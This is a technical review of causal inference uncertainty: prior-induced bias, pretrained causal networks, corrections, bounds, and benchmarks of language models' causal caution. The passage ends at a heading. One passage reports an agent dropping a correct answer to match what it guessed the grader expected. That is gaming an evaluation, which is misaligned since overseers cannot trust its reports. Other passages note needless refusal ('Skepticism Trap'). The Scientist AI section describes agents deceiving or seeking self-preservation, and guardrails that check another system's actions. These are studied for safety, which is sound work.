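P. Richard Hahn and colleagues described the resulting bias for linear regression in 2018. In the drug study with severity recorded, the drug does nothing, but mild cases are 40 percentage points more likely to recover than severe ones. Mild cases make up 75% of the treated and 25% of the untreated, so the treated group's recovery rate is 0.5 × 40 = 20 points higher. If a prior shrinks the estimated influence of severity to 20 points, the model attributes only 0.5 × 20 = 10 points of that difference to severity and the other 10 to the drug.

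A few thousand patients would outweigh such a prior if there were only a single yes-or-no characteristic. But with many characteristics or flexible functions, the bias can shrink so slowly that the intervals miss the true effect more often as the sample grows. The table shows an example in which each sixteenfold increase in sample size halves the bias but cuts the standard error to a quarter.

| Patients | Bias | Standard error | Actual coverage of a 95% interval |
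|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 92% |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 83% |
| 25,600 | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 48% |
| 409,600 | 0.0125 | 0.003 | 2% |

Melnychuk and colleagues call this prior-induced confounding bias. They note that the bias typically shrinks slowly with smooth priors, such as Gaussian processes, and never disappears with some very general priors.

Hahn, Jared Murray and Carlos Carvalho proposed Bayesian causal forests in 2020 to address the problem. Their model is

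Y = m(x, ê(x)) + τ(x) · T + noise,

where m and τ are sums of small decision trees and ê(x) is an estimate of the propensity score. Without ê(x), the trees would need many splits to reproduce a pattern such as "sicker patients get the drug less often", and the prior penalises every split. With it, one split can capture much of the pattern. Separate priors on m and τ also let the analyst assume that effects vary little between patients without weakening the adjustment for confounding. The method needs a good estimate of the propensity score, and it can't adjust for anything missing from x.

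### How simulations become a prior

A prior-data fitted network (PFN) replaces an explicit prior with a simulator. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random causal model from the simulator.
2. Generate an observational dataset from that model.
3. Use the same model to generate the answer to a causal question, such as how a new patient would fare with the drug.
4. Give the network the dataset and the question, and adjust its weights so that it assigns a higher probability to the correct answer.

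An analyst gives the trained network a real dataset and a question. The weights stay fixed, and one pass through the network produces a distribution of answers. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) trained their network, Do-PFN, in 48 hours on a single graphics card, using simulated datasets of up to 2,200 cases and graphs of up to 10 variables.

The training rule explains why the output approximates a Bayesian posterior. Suppose many simulated datasets look like the drug study without severity records. The drug works in 90% of the causal models behind them, and hidden severity explains the difference in the other 10%. If the network assigns probability q to the drug working, its average penalty is −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.9. The network therefore learns to report 90%. That figure comes from the simulator, and the hospital's records can't correct it, just as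 they can't correct an explicit prior about hidden confounding.

*Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) recommends pretrained causal networks partly because an analyst doesn't have to choose and train a new estimator for every dataset. But the analyst still has to choose a network trained on simulations that resemble the problem, and many simulators leave out hidden confounding.

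### What the networks assume and what they output

Available pretrained causal networks include CausalPFN (Balazadeh and colleagues, 2025) and CausalFM (Ma and colleagues, 2026). Researchers also use TabPFN, a general network that predicts one column of a table from the others, to estimate the outcome functions and the propensity score. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (Danisman, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the simulators and outputs of the three causal networks.

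| Network | Causal assumption in the simulations | What the output distribution describes |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | Treatment depends only on recorded characteristics, so there is no hidden confounding | The expected outcome under each treatment |
| Do-PFN | Random causal graphs, including some with hidden confounders | One person's outcome under a chosen treatment |
| CausalFM | Separate simulators, each with its own conditions for identifying the effect | One person's effect, Y(1) − Y(0) |

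These distributions can have very different widths without contradicting one another. Suppose each treatment group contains 10,000 patients with the same x, and blood pressure within each group has a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. A 95% interval for the mean outcome under one treatment is about ±0.2 mmHg. The interval for one patient's outcome is about ±20 mmHg, and the interval for one patient's effect is about ±28 mmHg if the two potential outcomes are independent. A user who mistook the first interval for the third would underestimate the uncertainty about a patient's effect more than a hundredfold.

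Some researchers disagree about what CausalPFN's output represents. Melnychuk and colleagues treat it as uncertainty about the mean outcome for people with the same x. Danisman and colleagues say that the simulator's expected outcomes also vary with characteristics that x doesn't capture. If so, the intervals include some variation between people and wouldn't shrink to zero with unlimited data.

### Does Do-PFN overstate its uncertainty?

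In their 2026 paper, Melnychuk and colleagues say they left Do-PFN out of their experiments because it overestimates uncertainty. They attribute this to the simulations it was trained on, in which the data don't always determine the effect, citing Ma and colleagues for the criticism. Developers of CausalPFN and of CausalFM co-wrote the 2026 paper.

Robertson and colleagues found that Do-PFN's intervals were slightly too wide when the effect was identifiable, but had about the right coverage in a test with a hidden confounder.

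Much of the disagreement depends on what the analyst already knows. Suppose a very large study finds a difference of 0.20. In half of the simulated worlds that match the data, there is no hidden confounding and the effect is 0.20. In the other half, hidden confounding scatters the effect around 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The correct posterior has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.15²), or about 0.11, however large the study is. An analyst who knows that the records include every confounder should use a narrower posterior, but one who doesn't know this would be overconfident in doing so.

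The calibration test is weak evidence about real data. Its datasets came from the same family of equations as the training data, so it mainly shows that the network learned its simulator. The test systems were also nearly deterministic. The noise added to each variable typically had a standard deviation of about 0.05, compared with 1 to 3 for the underlying causes. Robertson and colleagues suggest that hidden confounders can leave traces in the data that help Do-PFN narrow down the effect. Such traces should be easier to find in these systems than in hospital records. The test also checked intervals for outcomes, not for treatment effects.

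### Measuring the confounding that a prior expects

Melnychuk and colleagues measure the confounding in a simulated dataset as

Δ = ATE − (E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0]),

after rescaling the outcome to have a standard deviation of 1. In the drug study, the ATE is 0, the raw difference is 0.20 and recovery has a standard deviation of 0.5, so Δ is −0.40.

Each network's simulator generated 512 datasets of 10,000 cases each. TabPFN's simulator has no treatment variable, so one was added in a similar style. Values of Δ clustered closely around zero for TabPFN, CausalPFN and CausalFM. Unlike with Gaussian processes, they didn't cluster more tightly as the number of characteristics grew.

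This is a warning sign, but it doesn't show how biased an estimate will be. Enough data can outweigh a prior that gives strong confounding a low but nonzero probability. Melnychuk and colleagues also say the exact bias is too complicated to compute for these networks.

### The one-step correction

Their remedy adjusts each draw from the posterior using the recorded outcomes. Andrew Yiu and colleagues published the general method in 2025. For each draw of the outcome functions and the propensity score e(x), the corrected ATE is

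Σᵢ wᵢ { μ₁(xᵢ) − μ₀(xᵢ) + (Tᵢ − e(xᵢ)) / [e(xᵢ)(1 − e(xᵢ))] · (Yᵢ − μ_Tᵢ(xᵢ)) }.

Here μ_Tᵢ(xᵢ) is the predicted outcome under the treatment that person i received. The weights wᵢ are random, add up to 1, and represent uncertainty about how common each kind of patient is. The expression in braces is the previous section's doubly robust stand-in for an individual effect, but here only its average needs to be right.

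The drug study shows how the correction works. The model that shrank the influence of severity estimated an effect of 0.10. The correct propensity scores are 0.75 for mild cases and 0.25 for severe ones.

| Group | Share of patients | Predicted recovery | Actual recovery | Multiplier | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, mild | 37.5% | 0.65 | 0.70 | 1.33 | 0.025 |
| Treated, severe | 12.5% | 0.45 | 0.30 | 4 | −0.075 |
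| Untreated, mild | 12.5% | 0.55 | 0.70 | −4 | −0.075 |
| Untreated, severe | 37.5% | 0.35 | 0.30 | −1.33 | 0.025 |

The contributions add up to −0.10, so the corrected effect is zero, which is the true value. If the propensity scores were somewhat wrong, at 0.70 and 0.30, the corrected effect would be about 0.03. As with the B-Learner, the remaining error depends on the product of the errors in the two models.

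If the hospital doesn't record severity, the correction has no effect. The model predicts 60% recovery with the drug and 40% without it, and its errors average zero in both groups, so the estimate stays at 0.20.

Melnychuk and colleagues use a theorem that guarantees the corrected posterior in large samples. In addition to the usual causal assumptions, it has three conditions:

- The product of the worst errors in the outcome functions and in 1/e(x), multiplied by √n, must go to zero. These are the worst errors within a set of functions that holds nearly all of the posterior probability.
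- Prediction errors must be bounded, and the propensity scores in the posterior draws must stay away from 0 and 1.
- The plausible functions must not be too flexible. Splitting the sample can replace this condition, under some further requirements.

The first condition holds if, for example, both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4). The posterior then approaches the normal distribution of a standard frequentist estimator, so its 95% credible intervals have about 95% coverage. Statisticians call a result of this kind a Bernstein–von Mises theorem.

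### From separate predictions to one posterior

Applying the correction to a PFN requires an extra step, because the network gives a separate distribution for each patient and doesn't show how errors for different patients are related. Suppose it gives the estimated effect for each of 100 patients a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation of the average effect could then be 0.01, if the errors are independent, or 0.1, if they are perfectly correlated.

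Melnychuk and colleagues fill this gap with a martingale posterior. The procedure draws an outcome for an imaginary additional patient from the current prediction, updates the prediction as if that patient were real, and repeats this 100 times. This produces one plausible outcome function for all patients, and repeating the whole process 100 times produces a posterior. TabPFN supplies only the starting prediction. A simpler statistical formula called a copula performs the updates, because updating repeatedly with TabPFN is slow and can introduce bias.

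The authors chose TabPFN because it can predict both outcomes and treatments. CausalPFN doesn't estimate propensity scores, so they combined its outcome predictions with TabPFN's propensity scores.

### How well the correction worked

The synthetic test data had 25 characteristics and strong confounding, with Δ of about −0.5. To check calibration, Melnychuk and colleagues recorded the share of the posterior below the true effect in each of 40 runs. For a calibrated method, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table gives the largest gap from an even spread, so 0 is ideal and 1 is the worst. The corrected rows use one of several versions of the procedure.

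| Method | 100 training cases | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN, uncorrected | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CausalPFN, corrected | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| TabPFN, uncorrected | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| TabPFN, corrected | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

CausalPFN's uncorrected posterior failed almost completely, even though its assumption of no hidden confounding held. The correction helped considerably with 500 or 1,000 cases but didn't produce good calibration. With 40 runs, a calibrated method would exceed 0.21 only about 5% of the time, and the best result in the table is 0.34.

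Melnychuk and colleagues say that the correction always helps up to 5,000 training cases, but their figures for TabPFN contradict this. At 5,000 cases, the corrected version scored 0.83 and the uncorrected one 0.39. The decline therefore begins between 1,000 and 5,000 cases.

The failures come mainly from the propensity scores. TabPFN's error in the inverse propensity score, 1/e(x), was lowest at 1,000 cases and then grew, because the network estimated scores near 0 and 1 poorly. The combined error in the theorem's first condition should have kept falling as the sample grew, but it increased beyond 5,000 cases. CausalPFN's outcome predictions also got worse with more data, perhaps because its training datasets had at most about 2,000 cases. The authors attribute the failures to the networks, not the correction. They may be right, but a user with 10,000 patients would still have been better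 off using TabPFN without the correction.

On the IHDP benchmark, where Δ is only about −0.02, calibration gaps ranged from 0.04 to 0.14 over 100 splits of the data, and an uncorrected version of TabPFN had the smallest. These gaps are close to what chance would produce, so the benchmark can't show which version is better. The correction also moved CausalPFN's posterior further from the normal distribution that the theory predicts, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this distribution when overlap is poor, as it is in IHDP.

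The largest test used 77 simulated settings from ACIC 2016. It compared two corrected versions of TabPFN with two uncorrected ones. A corrected version came closest to the theoretical distribution in 71% of runs and had the best calibration in 57% of settings. For CausalPFN, the test compared two corrected versions with one uncorrected version, so a corrected version would be best about two-thirds of the time if all three were equally good. A corrected version came closest to the theoretical distribution in 46% or 60% of runs and had the best calibration in 69% or 68% of settings, depending on a parameter that controls the width of CausalPFN's output, which is little evidence of an overall improvement.

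Most of the ACIC settings have |Δ| below 0.25, a range that the networks' simulators cover well. Where |Δ| was about 0.25 or more, the correction almost always helped both networks. An analyst can't calculate Δ for real data without knowing the ATE, but a large gap between the raw difference and an adjusted estimate suggests strong confounding by recorded variables. The correction is most useful in those cases, if the propensity scores are accurate.

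The method applies only to average effects. Melnychuk and colleagues call its extension to CATEs an open problem.

### A network that outputs bounds

The correction assumes that the data identify the effect. In *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, Bellot and Dhir (2026) instead train a PFN for cases where hidden confounding leaves a range of effects consistent with the data. Their simulator draws a random causal graph and random shares of the response types in a canonical causal model, so every causal explanation of discrete data has some chance of appearing in training. For a new dataset, the network outputs a distribution over the answer to a causal question, and the range of this distribution serves as the bounds on that answer.

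The main experiment has two yes-or-no variables and compares the network with Zhang and colleagues' slower sampling method. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

| Cases | Network: coverage | Width | Time | Sampler: coverage | Width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 0.70 | 4 ms | 100% | 0.92 | 1,053 ms |
| 100 | 100% | 0.67 | 9 ms | 100% | 0.71 | 1,147 ms |
| 400 | 100% | 0.63 | 25 ms | 100% | 0.63 | 1,521 ms |

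The network was about 60 to 250 times as fast. The sampler needs a causal graph, so it had to combine its ranges for every possible graph, which puts it at a slight disadvantage in the comparison of widths. Bellot and Dhir also tested three yes-or-no variables, with the graph fixed to the one for an instrumental variable. The network's 95% intervals covered 90% of the true answers with 10 cases and 98.5% with 400. Exact bounds are already available for both problems, so the experiments don't show whether the network works on problems with many variables and no formula, where it would be most useful.

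The paper also claims a coverage guarantee that appears to be wrong as stated. According to its second theorem, a 95% credible set from the network contains the whole identified set with probability approaching 95% as the sample grows. But by its first theorem, the network's output approaches the prior restricted to causal models that fit the data, and a 95% set from that distribution will usually omit the ends of the identified set.

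The drug study without severity records is a counterexample. The share of patients who would recover if everyone took the drug can be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.80. Assume a graph in which the drug may affect recovery and a hidden factor may affect both, with a uniform prior over the eight types of patient. With unlimited data, the posterior for this share is the distribution of

0.30 + 0.20u + 0.30v,

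where u and v are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Its central 95% interval is 0.35 to 0.75. This never contains the whole identified set, so the probability in the theorem approaches zero and not 95%. The result of Moon and Schorfheide, that credible sets lie inside the identified set in large samples, leads to the same conclusion.

The proof relies on a theorem by Brendan Kline and Elie Tamer about credible sets for the identified set. Such a credible set must contain both ends of the range with 95% posterior probability, a stricter requirement than containing 95% of the posterior for the effect. The experiments measure how often the intervals contain randomly simulated answers, few of which lie near the ends, so high coverage there doesn't resolve the problem.

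The paper's claim about the full range of the posterior is sounder. With unlimited data and a perfect network, that range equals the identified set. But networks that divide the answers into bins normally give every bin a nonzero probability, so an analyst has to choose a cutoff, and the bounds depend on it. Training the network to predict the two ends of the identified set would be safer.

### Uncertain graphs

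Dhir, Diaconu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the results of interventions when the causal graph is unknown. Their method averages over the graphs that could have produced the data, so the analyst doesn't need to pick one. Bellot and Dhir point out that the resulting distribution may not give valid bounds, because the simulator may never produce some effects that fit the data.

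A distribution of outcomes can also hide the disagreement between graphs. Take the earlier example of two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.6, where X causes Y or Y causes X with equal probability. If someone sets X to 1, Y has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8 under the first graph, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the second. Averaging the two distributions gives a single peak, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.95. A user would see an ordinary prediction and no sign that the effect is either 0.6 or 0. To show the disagreement, the network would have to report a distribution of the average effect, which has separate peaks at 0 and 0.6.

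Reuter and colleagues (2026) let the analyst supply partial causal knowledge by marking the influence between each pair of variables as present, absent or unknown. In this example, knowing that X came before Y would rule out the second graph.

### Learning both outcomes together

Do-PFN and CausalPFN learn from one simulated outcome per person, so combining their outputs into an individual effect normally means assuming that Y(1) and Y(0) are independent. A simulator can generate both outcomes for the same person, so Danisman and colleagues train a network on the pair. The simulations then let the network learn ρ, the correlation between the two outcomes among people with the same x. Danisman and colleagues report that training on pairs improved both estimates and uncertainty over the original networks in most of their tests.

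Even a randomised trial doesn't determine ρ (see the previous section), so the network's estimate of it depends on the simulator. Danisman and colleagues argue that more data improves the estimate, because the posterior concentrates on causal models that fit the data. But models with different values of ρ can fit equally well, and more data then doesn't change their relative weights, which come from the simulator.

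Simulators can also favour a particular value of ρ for technical reasons. In Do-PFN's simulator, each variable equals a function of its causes plus noise. If the treatment acts directly on the outcome and the records include all the outcome's other causes, each person's Y(1) and Y(0) contain the same noise. The noise cancels in the difference, so ρ is 1 and everyone with the same x has the same effect. A network trained on such pairs could report a narrow interval because of how somebody wrote the simulator. An independence assumption may be implausible, but users can at least see and change it.

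### Reliability scores

Another option is to train a network to output a reliability score with each estimate. TCPFN does this, but its developers describe the scores as heuristics without guarantees.

The true effect is known in simulated data, so a network can learn which features of a dataset tend to accompany large errors. Small samples and poor overlap are visible in the data, so a score trained this way could detect them. Hidden confounding often leaves no trace, so the score can only reflect how common it is in the simulator, and the actual risk at a particular hospital could be much higher.

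## Can language models judge their own causal claims?

Many people now ask language models causal questions instead of running a causal analysis. These models learn to predict text, and any warning they give about a causal claim is usually a sentence such as "this may not be causal". A user needs to know whether the model gives such warnings when the evidence is weak and omits them when it is strong.

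What counts as a justified warning depends on the task.

| Task | Example | Justified warning |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling causal knowledge | Does this drug cause drowsiness? | The evidence is thin or disputed |
| Reasoning from a stated graph | Given these arrows and probabilities, would the drug help? | Not identifiable from this information |
| Analysing data | What did the drug do to the patients in this file? | Not identifiable, or an interval that reflects sampling and measurement error |

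A bare refusal isn't very useful. According to *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), a good refusal names the missing information and gives an answer for each way it could turn out. For example, the rows in the earlier table of 100,000 patients could stand for severity before treatment or for fever on the third day. A good reply would be that the drug does nothing if the rows show severity, but raises recovery by 20 points if they show fever and chance decided who took the drug.

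A model could also look safe by refusing everything, which the same paper calls the Skepticism Trap. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains that CausalT5K, a related benchmark of 5,147 cases, guards against this by scoring acceptance of valid claims and rejection of invalid ones separately.

### Recalling causal knowledge

Few studies measure how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy on causal questions. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) measured this for direct causes on six datasets with known causal graphs. The models' answers included too many direct causes, so the study tested whether agreement across differently worded prompts could identify the correct ones. For large models, agreement was higher for a real direct cause than for a false one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

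Agreement across prompts is good enough for ranking arrows, but it can't be read as the probability that an arrow is real. Keeping only arrows with agreement of at least 0.8 removed 45% of them and raised the share that were real from 25% to 33%. Some of the remaining errors may be indirect causes. For example, a model may report a direct arrow from smoking to cancer even if the reference graph includes a step in between.

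*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) tested older and smaller models. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 for an instruction-tuned model (one trained further to follow requests) and 0.13 for models without that training. The better-calibrated models were right only about a quarter of the time and gave nearly every answer a confidence of 30% to 35%, so their confidence was roughly correct on average but didn't help in deciding which answers to trust.

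### Reasoning from a stated graph

Zhijing Jin and colleagues introduced two influential tests in 2023. In Corr2Cause, a model reads a list of which variables are correlated and must decide whether a causal claim follows. For example, if A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other, and there are no hidden variables, then A directly causes C, because only the graph A → C ← B fits. The 17 models that Jin and colleagues tried scored close to chance. The correct label is "no" both when a claim is false and when the correlations leave it open, so the test doesn't show whether a model can tell these two cases apart.

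CLadder questions supply the graph and the probabilities. The version that *CRAwDAD* (2025) uses has 10,112 questions about associations, interventions and counterfactuals. In a simple example in this style, a drug affects recovery, nothing influences both taking the drug and recovering, and 40% of people recover without the drug and 60% with it. The question is whether giving people the drug would increase their chance of recovery, and the correct answer is yes.

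In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new CLadder questions and used them to test models from several years. They also trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of decision trees, on surface features such as the first two probabilities and the presence of words like "increase".

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with medium reasoning effort |
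|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5% | – |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |
| Random forest | 86.8% | – |

The random forest does so well because the generator leaves patterns in the questions. Many questions about average effects can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". In the drug study without severity records, the same comparison of 40% with 60% gives the wrong answer. The graph distinguishes the two cases, yet deleting it and the background conditions from the questions lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

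Clarke and colleagues conclude that strong models have most likely seen CLadder questions in training and learned the patterns. Some of their results don't fit this explanation well. In the questions about collider bias, the answer depends only on whether the wording is "affect" or "not affect", and the random forest scored 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70% on them even with reasoning, and GPT-5.2 scored 59%. A model that had learned the generator's patterns should have found these questions the easiest. Models may also do well without the graph because they assume there is no confounding unless the question mentions it, which is often right in CLadder.

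The models' scores on CounterBench, a similar test of counterfactuals, are hard to interpret too. All the commercial models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where chance is 50%, while the random forest scored 79.1%. Clarke and colleagues take this as evidence that success on CLadder doesn't generalise. But when every model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol scores near chance, the prompt or the answer key may be at fault, and they don't rule that out.

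A more basic limit of CLadder as a test of warnings is that every answer is yes or no. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the probabilities needed for the calculation, the correct response became "not identifiable from this information", but the models still gave the expected yes or no 61% to 71% of the time. This shows that they could guess, but not whether they would have abstained if the format had allowed it.

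### Analysing data

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) includes abstention among the graded answers. Each scene consists of a random causal graph, a story that describes it and a matching dataset. Agents, which are language models that can run code, answer questions about the scene. If the graph doesn't identify the effect, the only correct answer is to abstain. Twelve agents took a "realistic" exam of 100 tasks and a "hard" exam of 200, three times each.

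The table shows both kinds of abstention error for eight of the agents. The percentages are shares of the tasks where abstaining was correct or the agent abstained.

| Agent | Realistic: answered when it should have abstained | Hard: answered when it should have abstained | Hard: abstained needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 48.0% | 8.8% | 8.2% |
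| GPT-5.5 | 21.8% | 10.5% | 16.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.9% | 14.7% | 1.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 54.2% | 21.7% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.6% | 30.8% | 12.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 63.6% | 47.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% | 48.3% | 3.4% |

GPT-6 Astra's result shows that a language model can make this judgement reliably, at least on synthetic problems that offer the option to abstain. The realistic exam had only 16 tasks that called for abstention, so its figures are rough. Claude Fable 5.1's figures may also include safety refusals, which count as failures.

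The agents reconstructed the graph almost perfectly, so misreading it rarely caused their errors. Their most common error was to rely too much on an instrument. In one scene, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and unrecorded soil permeability influences both irrigation and erosion. The subsidy is a valid instrument, but as in the pharmacy example, it gives only bounds on the average effect unless the analyst makes further assumptions. Claude Opus 4.8 answered that the effect was identifiable by assuming a linear relationship that was not in the story. Kimi K2.6 worked out the correct answer, then rejected it because it guessed that the grader expected the textbook answer.

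Needless abstention was most common in front-door problems. In these problems, a hidden factor influences both treatment and outcome, but the treatment affects the outcome only through a recorded mediator that the hidden factor doesn't directly affect. An analyst can identify the treatment's effect by combining its effect on the mediator with the mediator's effect on the outcome. Agents often noticed the hidden factor and abstained without going on to use the mediator. A rule such as "warn whenever there is a hidden confounder" would lead to the same mistake.

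Even when the effect was identifiable and the agents answered, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect in only 39% of 2,231 cases. Coverage was 79% when the data contained exact measurements and 29% when noisy measurements replaced important variables in all but a few rows. Most agents computed their intervals with a bootstrap or a standard formula, methods that can leave out the error from reconstructing those variables.

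Leban and colleagues describe nearly three-quarters of the misses as good estimates with intervals that were too narrow. Their standard for a good estimate is loose, because it divides the error by 1 plus the size of the effect. In one task the true effect was −0.121, and Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013. The estimate was 86% too small, but its error on this scale is 0.09, well within the limit of 0.25. Widening the intervals would therefore fix fewer analyses than the classification suggests.

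### Caution that depends on the question

CausalDS explicitly allows agents to abstain, but managers asking for advice seldom mention that option. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models six business scenarios in which a correlation was weak evidence of causation. For example, firms that adopted AI had 15% lower labour costs, but they may also have differed from other firms in size and industry. One prompt asked for an academic examination "from the perspective of causal relationships", and the other for management advice. Each model answered each prompt ten times.

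A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or reverse causation. Between 92% and 100% of the academic answers were cautious, depending on the model, compared with 7% to 18% of the advisory ones. Nearly all the cautious advisory answers came from one scenario, in which the manager asked how to judge the matter. In the other five, where the request was for help with a proposal or plan, 1 answer in 200 was cautious. When Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their advice from the perspective of causal relationships, the share of cautious answers rose to between 73% and 100%.

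Okumura attributes the drop to the advisory setting, where training to be helpful may suppress caution. The design can't establish this, because the academic prompt mentioned causal relationships and the advisory prompt did not. That mention alone might explain the difference, and adding it to the advisory prompt would have tested this. Caution was also correct in all six scenarios, so a model that added the same caveat to a perfect randomised trial would have scored just as well. The result still matters to users, because these models could identify the problem but seldom did so when they weren't asked about it.

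### When every answer agrees

A common way to measure a language model's confidence is to ask it the same question repeatedly and see how often the answers agree. This detects errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but not errors from an assumption the model makes every time.

Clarke and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 one CLadder question 100 times, and it answered correctly 8 times. For a yes-or-no question, that would normally mean 92% agreement on the wrong answer. In the irrigation scene, seven of the twelve agents wrongly treated the effect as identifiable in all three runs, so even a vote across different companies' models could have failed. In the task where the true effect was −0.121, all eight leading agents missed it in every run. Ensembles miss hidden confounding for the same reason, since their members can agree on a wrong answer.

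Running the model several times does help when the answer depends on an arbitrary choice of method. In another CausalDS task, the treated and untreated groups barely overlapped, and the true effect was 0.42. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in its three runs because it adjusted for the confounder differently each time. A user who saw all three estimates would know not to rely on any one of them.

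Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, argue for a different measure. Machine learning researchers usually define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about a model's weights. The paper extends it to any uncertainty that some further observation could reduce, including a user's reply to a question. If X is the question, Y the answer and C the extra information, the reducible part is

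H[P(Y | X)] − E_C H[P(Y | X, C)],

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is.

Suppose a model assigns equal probability to two readings of the earlier table of 100,000 patients: the rows show either severity before treatment or fever afterwards. It gives a 10% probability that the drug works under the first reading and 90% under the second, so the overall probability is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Once the user says what the rows mean, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, so the answer provides 0.53 bits of information about whether the drug works. Another 100,000 records of the same kind would provide almost none. A chat system that used this distinction between identification and sampling uncertainty would ask what the rows mean instead of just reporting low confidence.

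However, this measure has the same weakness as repeated answers. The expected gain from a question can't exceed the initial entropy. If a model is certain that the subsidy identifies the effect of irrigation, its entropy is zero, and so is the expected gain from any question. The model has to give the alternative explanation some probability before the measure can identify a question that would test it.

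### The Scientist AI proposal

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system designed to consider many explanations at once. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they argue that AI agents trained by current methods may deceive people or pursue goals nobody gave them, such as self-preservation. Their alternative, Scientist AI, would have no goals of its own and would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories, including causal ones, to explain the data and give each a probability. Another would answer questions by averaging over these theories.

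The proposal has two safety arguments. A system that doesn't pursue outcomes should have no reason to mislead its users, and a system that averages over theories should be less likely to be confidently wrong. The second argument matters most when Scientist AI serves as a guardrail that checks another system's actions. Suppose an agent wants to change a hospital's dosing software. Theories with a combined probability of 90% predict no harm, and the remaining 10% predict a 50% chance of harm. The average risk is 5%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the change. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would report no risk and allow it.

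Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea. Some components already exist on a small scale, such as the generative flow networks described earlier, which Bengio helped develop. *CausalDS* tested only language-model agents, so its results don't show whether a Scientist AI would abstain more reliably.

Computation is a serious obstacle, because theories about a hospital or an economy would involve far more variables than the graphs discussed earlier. The system would have to approximate the average over theories, and if the approximation leaves out those that predict harm, it will understate the risk.

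Priors are a problem even with perfect computation. If the data can't distinguish the harmless theories from the dangerous ones in the hospital example, the 10% comes entirely from the prior. A prior of 1% would put the risk at 0.5%, and the guardrail would allow the change. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues studied a more cautious rule based on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. That rule puts the risk at 50% under either prior, as long as 1% counts as plausible, but it would also block many harmless actions.

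Neither rule helps if the true explanation is missing from the system's theories. More data would then concentrate the probability on whichever wrong theory fits best, and the system could become more confident as it learned. A system that averages over theories can report that its theories conflict, but it can't calculate the risk from a theory it never generated.

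## What does knowing the uncertainty improve in practice?

An uncertainty estimate is useful if it improves a decision, such as when to withhold a recommendation, what data to collect next, or how much weight to give a finding. Most of the evidence that these estimates help comes from simulated outcomes. One study below estimated the benefit from real hospital records, but none of the studies compared real decisions made with and without uncertainty estimates.

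### Deferring to a doctor

A deferral rule recommends a treatment only if the whole range of plausible effects lies on one side of zero. Otherwise, it passes the case to a person or leaves current practice unchanged. When researchers simulate the outcomes, they can count the rule's errors directly. Jesson reports that in the tests on IHDP and ACIC 2016 described earlier, deferring by epistemic variance reduced errors more than propensity trimming did, while withholding fewer recommendations.

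With real records, nobody knows which recommendations were right. The clinical framework of Gutman and colleagues deals with this in seven steps:

1. Choose a single decision at a fixed time, with few options, no clear guideline and an outcome that doctors care about.
2. Ask doctors what influences their choice, and check that the records contain it.
3. Estimate propensity scores and defer patients whose scores are extreme.
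4. Simulate outcomes for the real patients to see whether the dataset is large enough.
5. Train several CATE models and discard those that predict outcomes badly.
6. Compute a range for each remaining patient's effect, and defer if it includes zero.
7. Estimate the average outcome under the resulting policy for patients held out from training, and compare it with current care and with simple rules such as treating everyone.

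If the early checks fail, the team should change the question or abandon the project. The average outcome in the last step, called the policy value, is

(share with a recommendation) × (their estimated average outcome if doctors follow it) + (share deferred) × (their recorded average outcome).

The formula assumes that doctors treat deferred patients as they always have.

### The heart failure study

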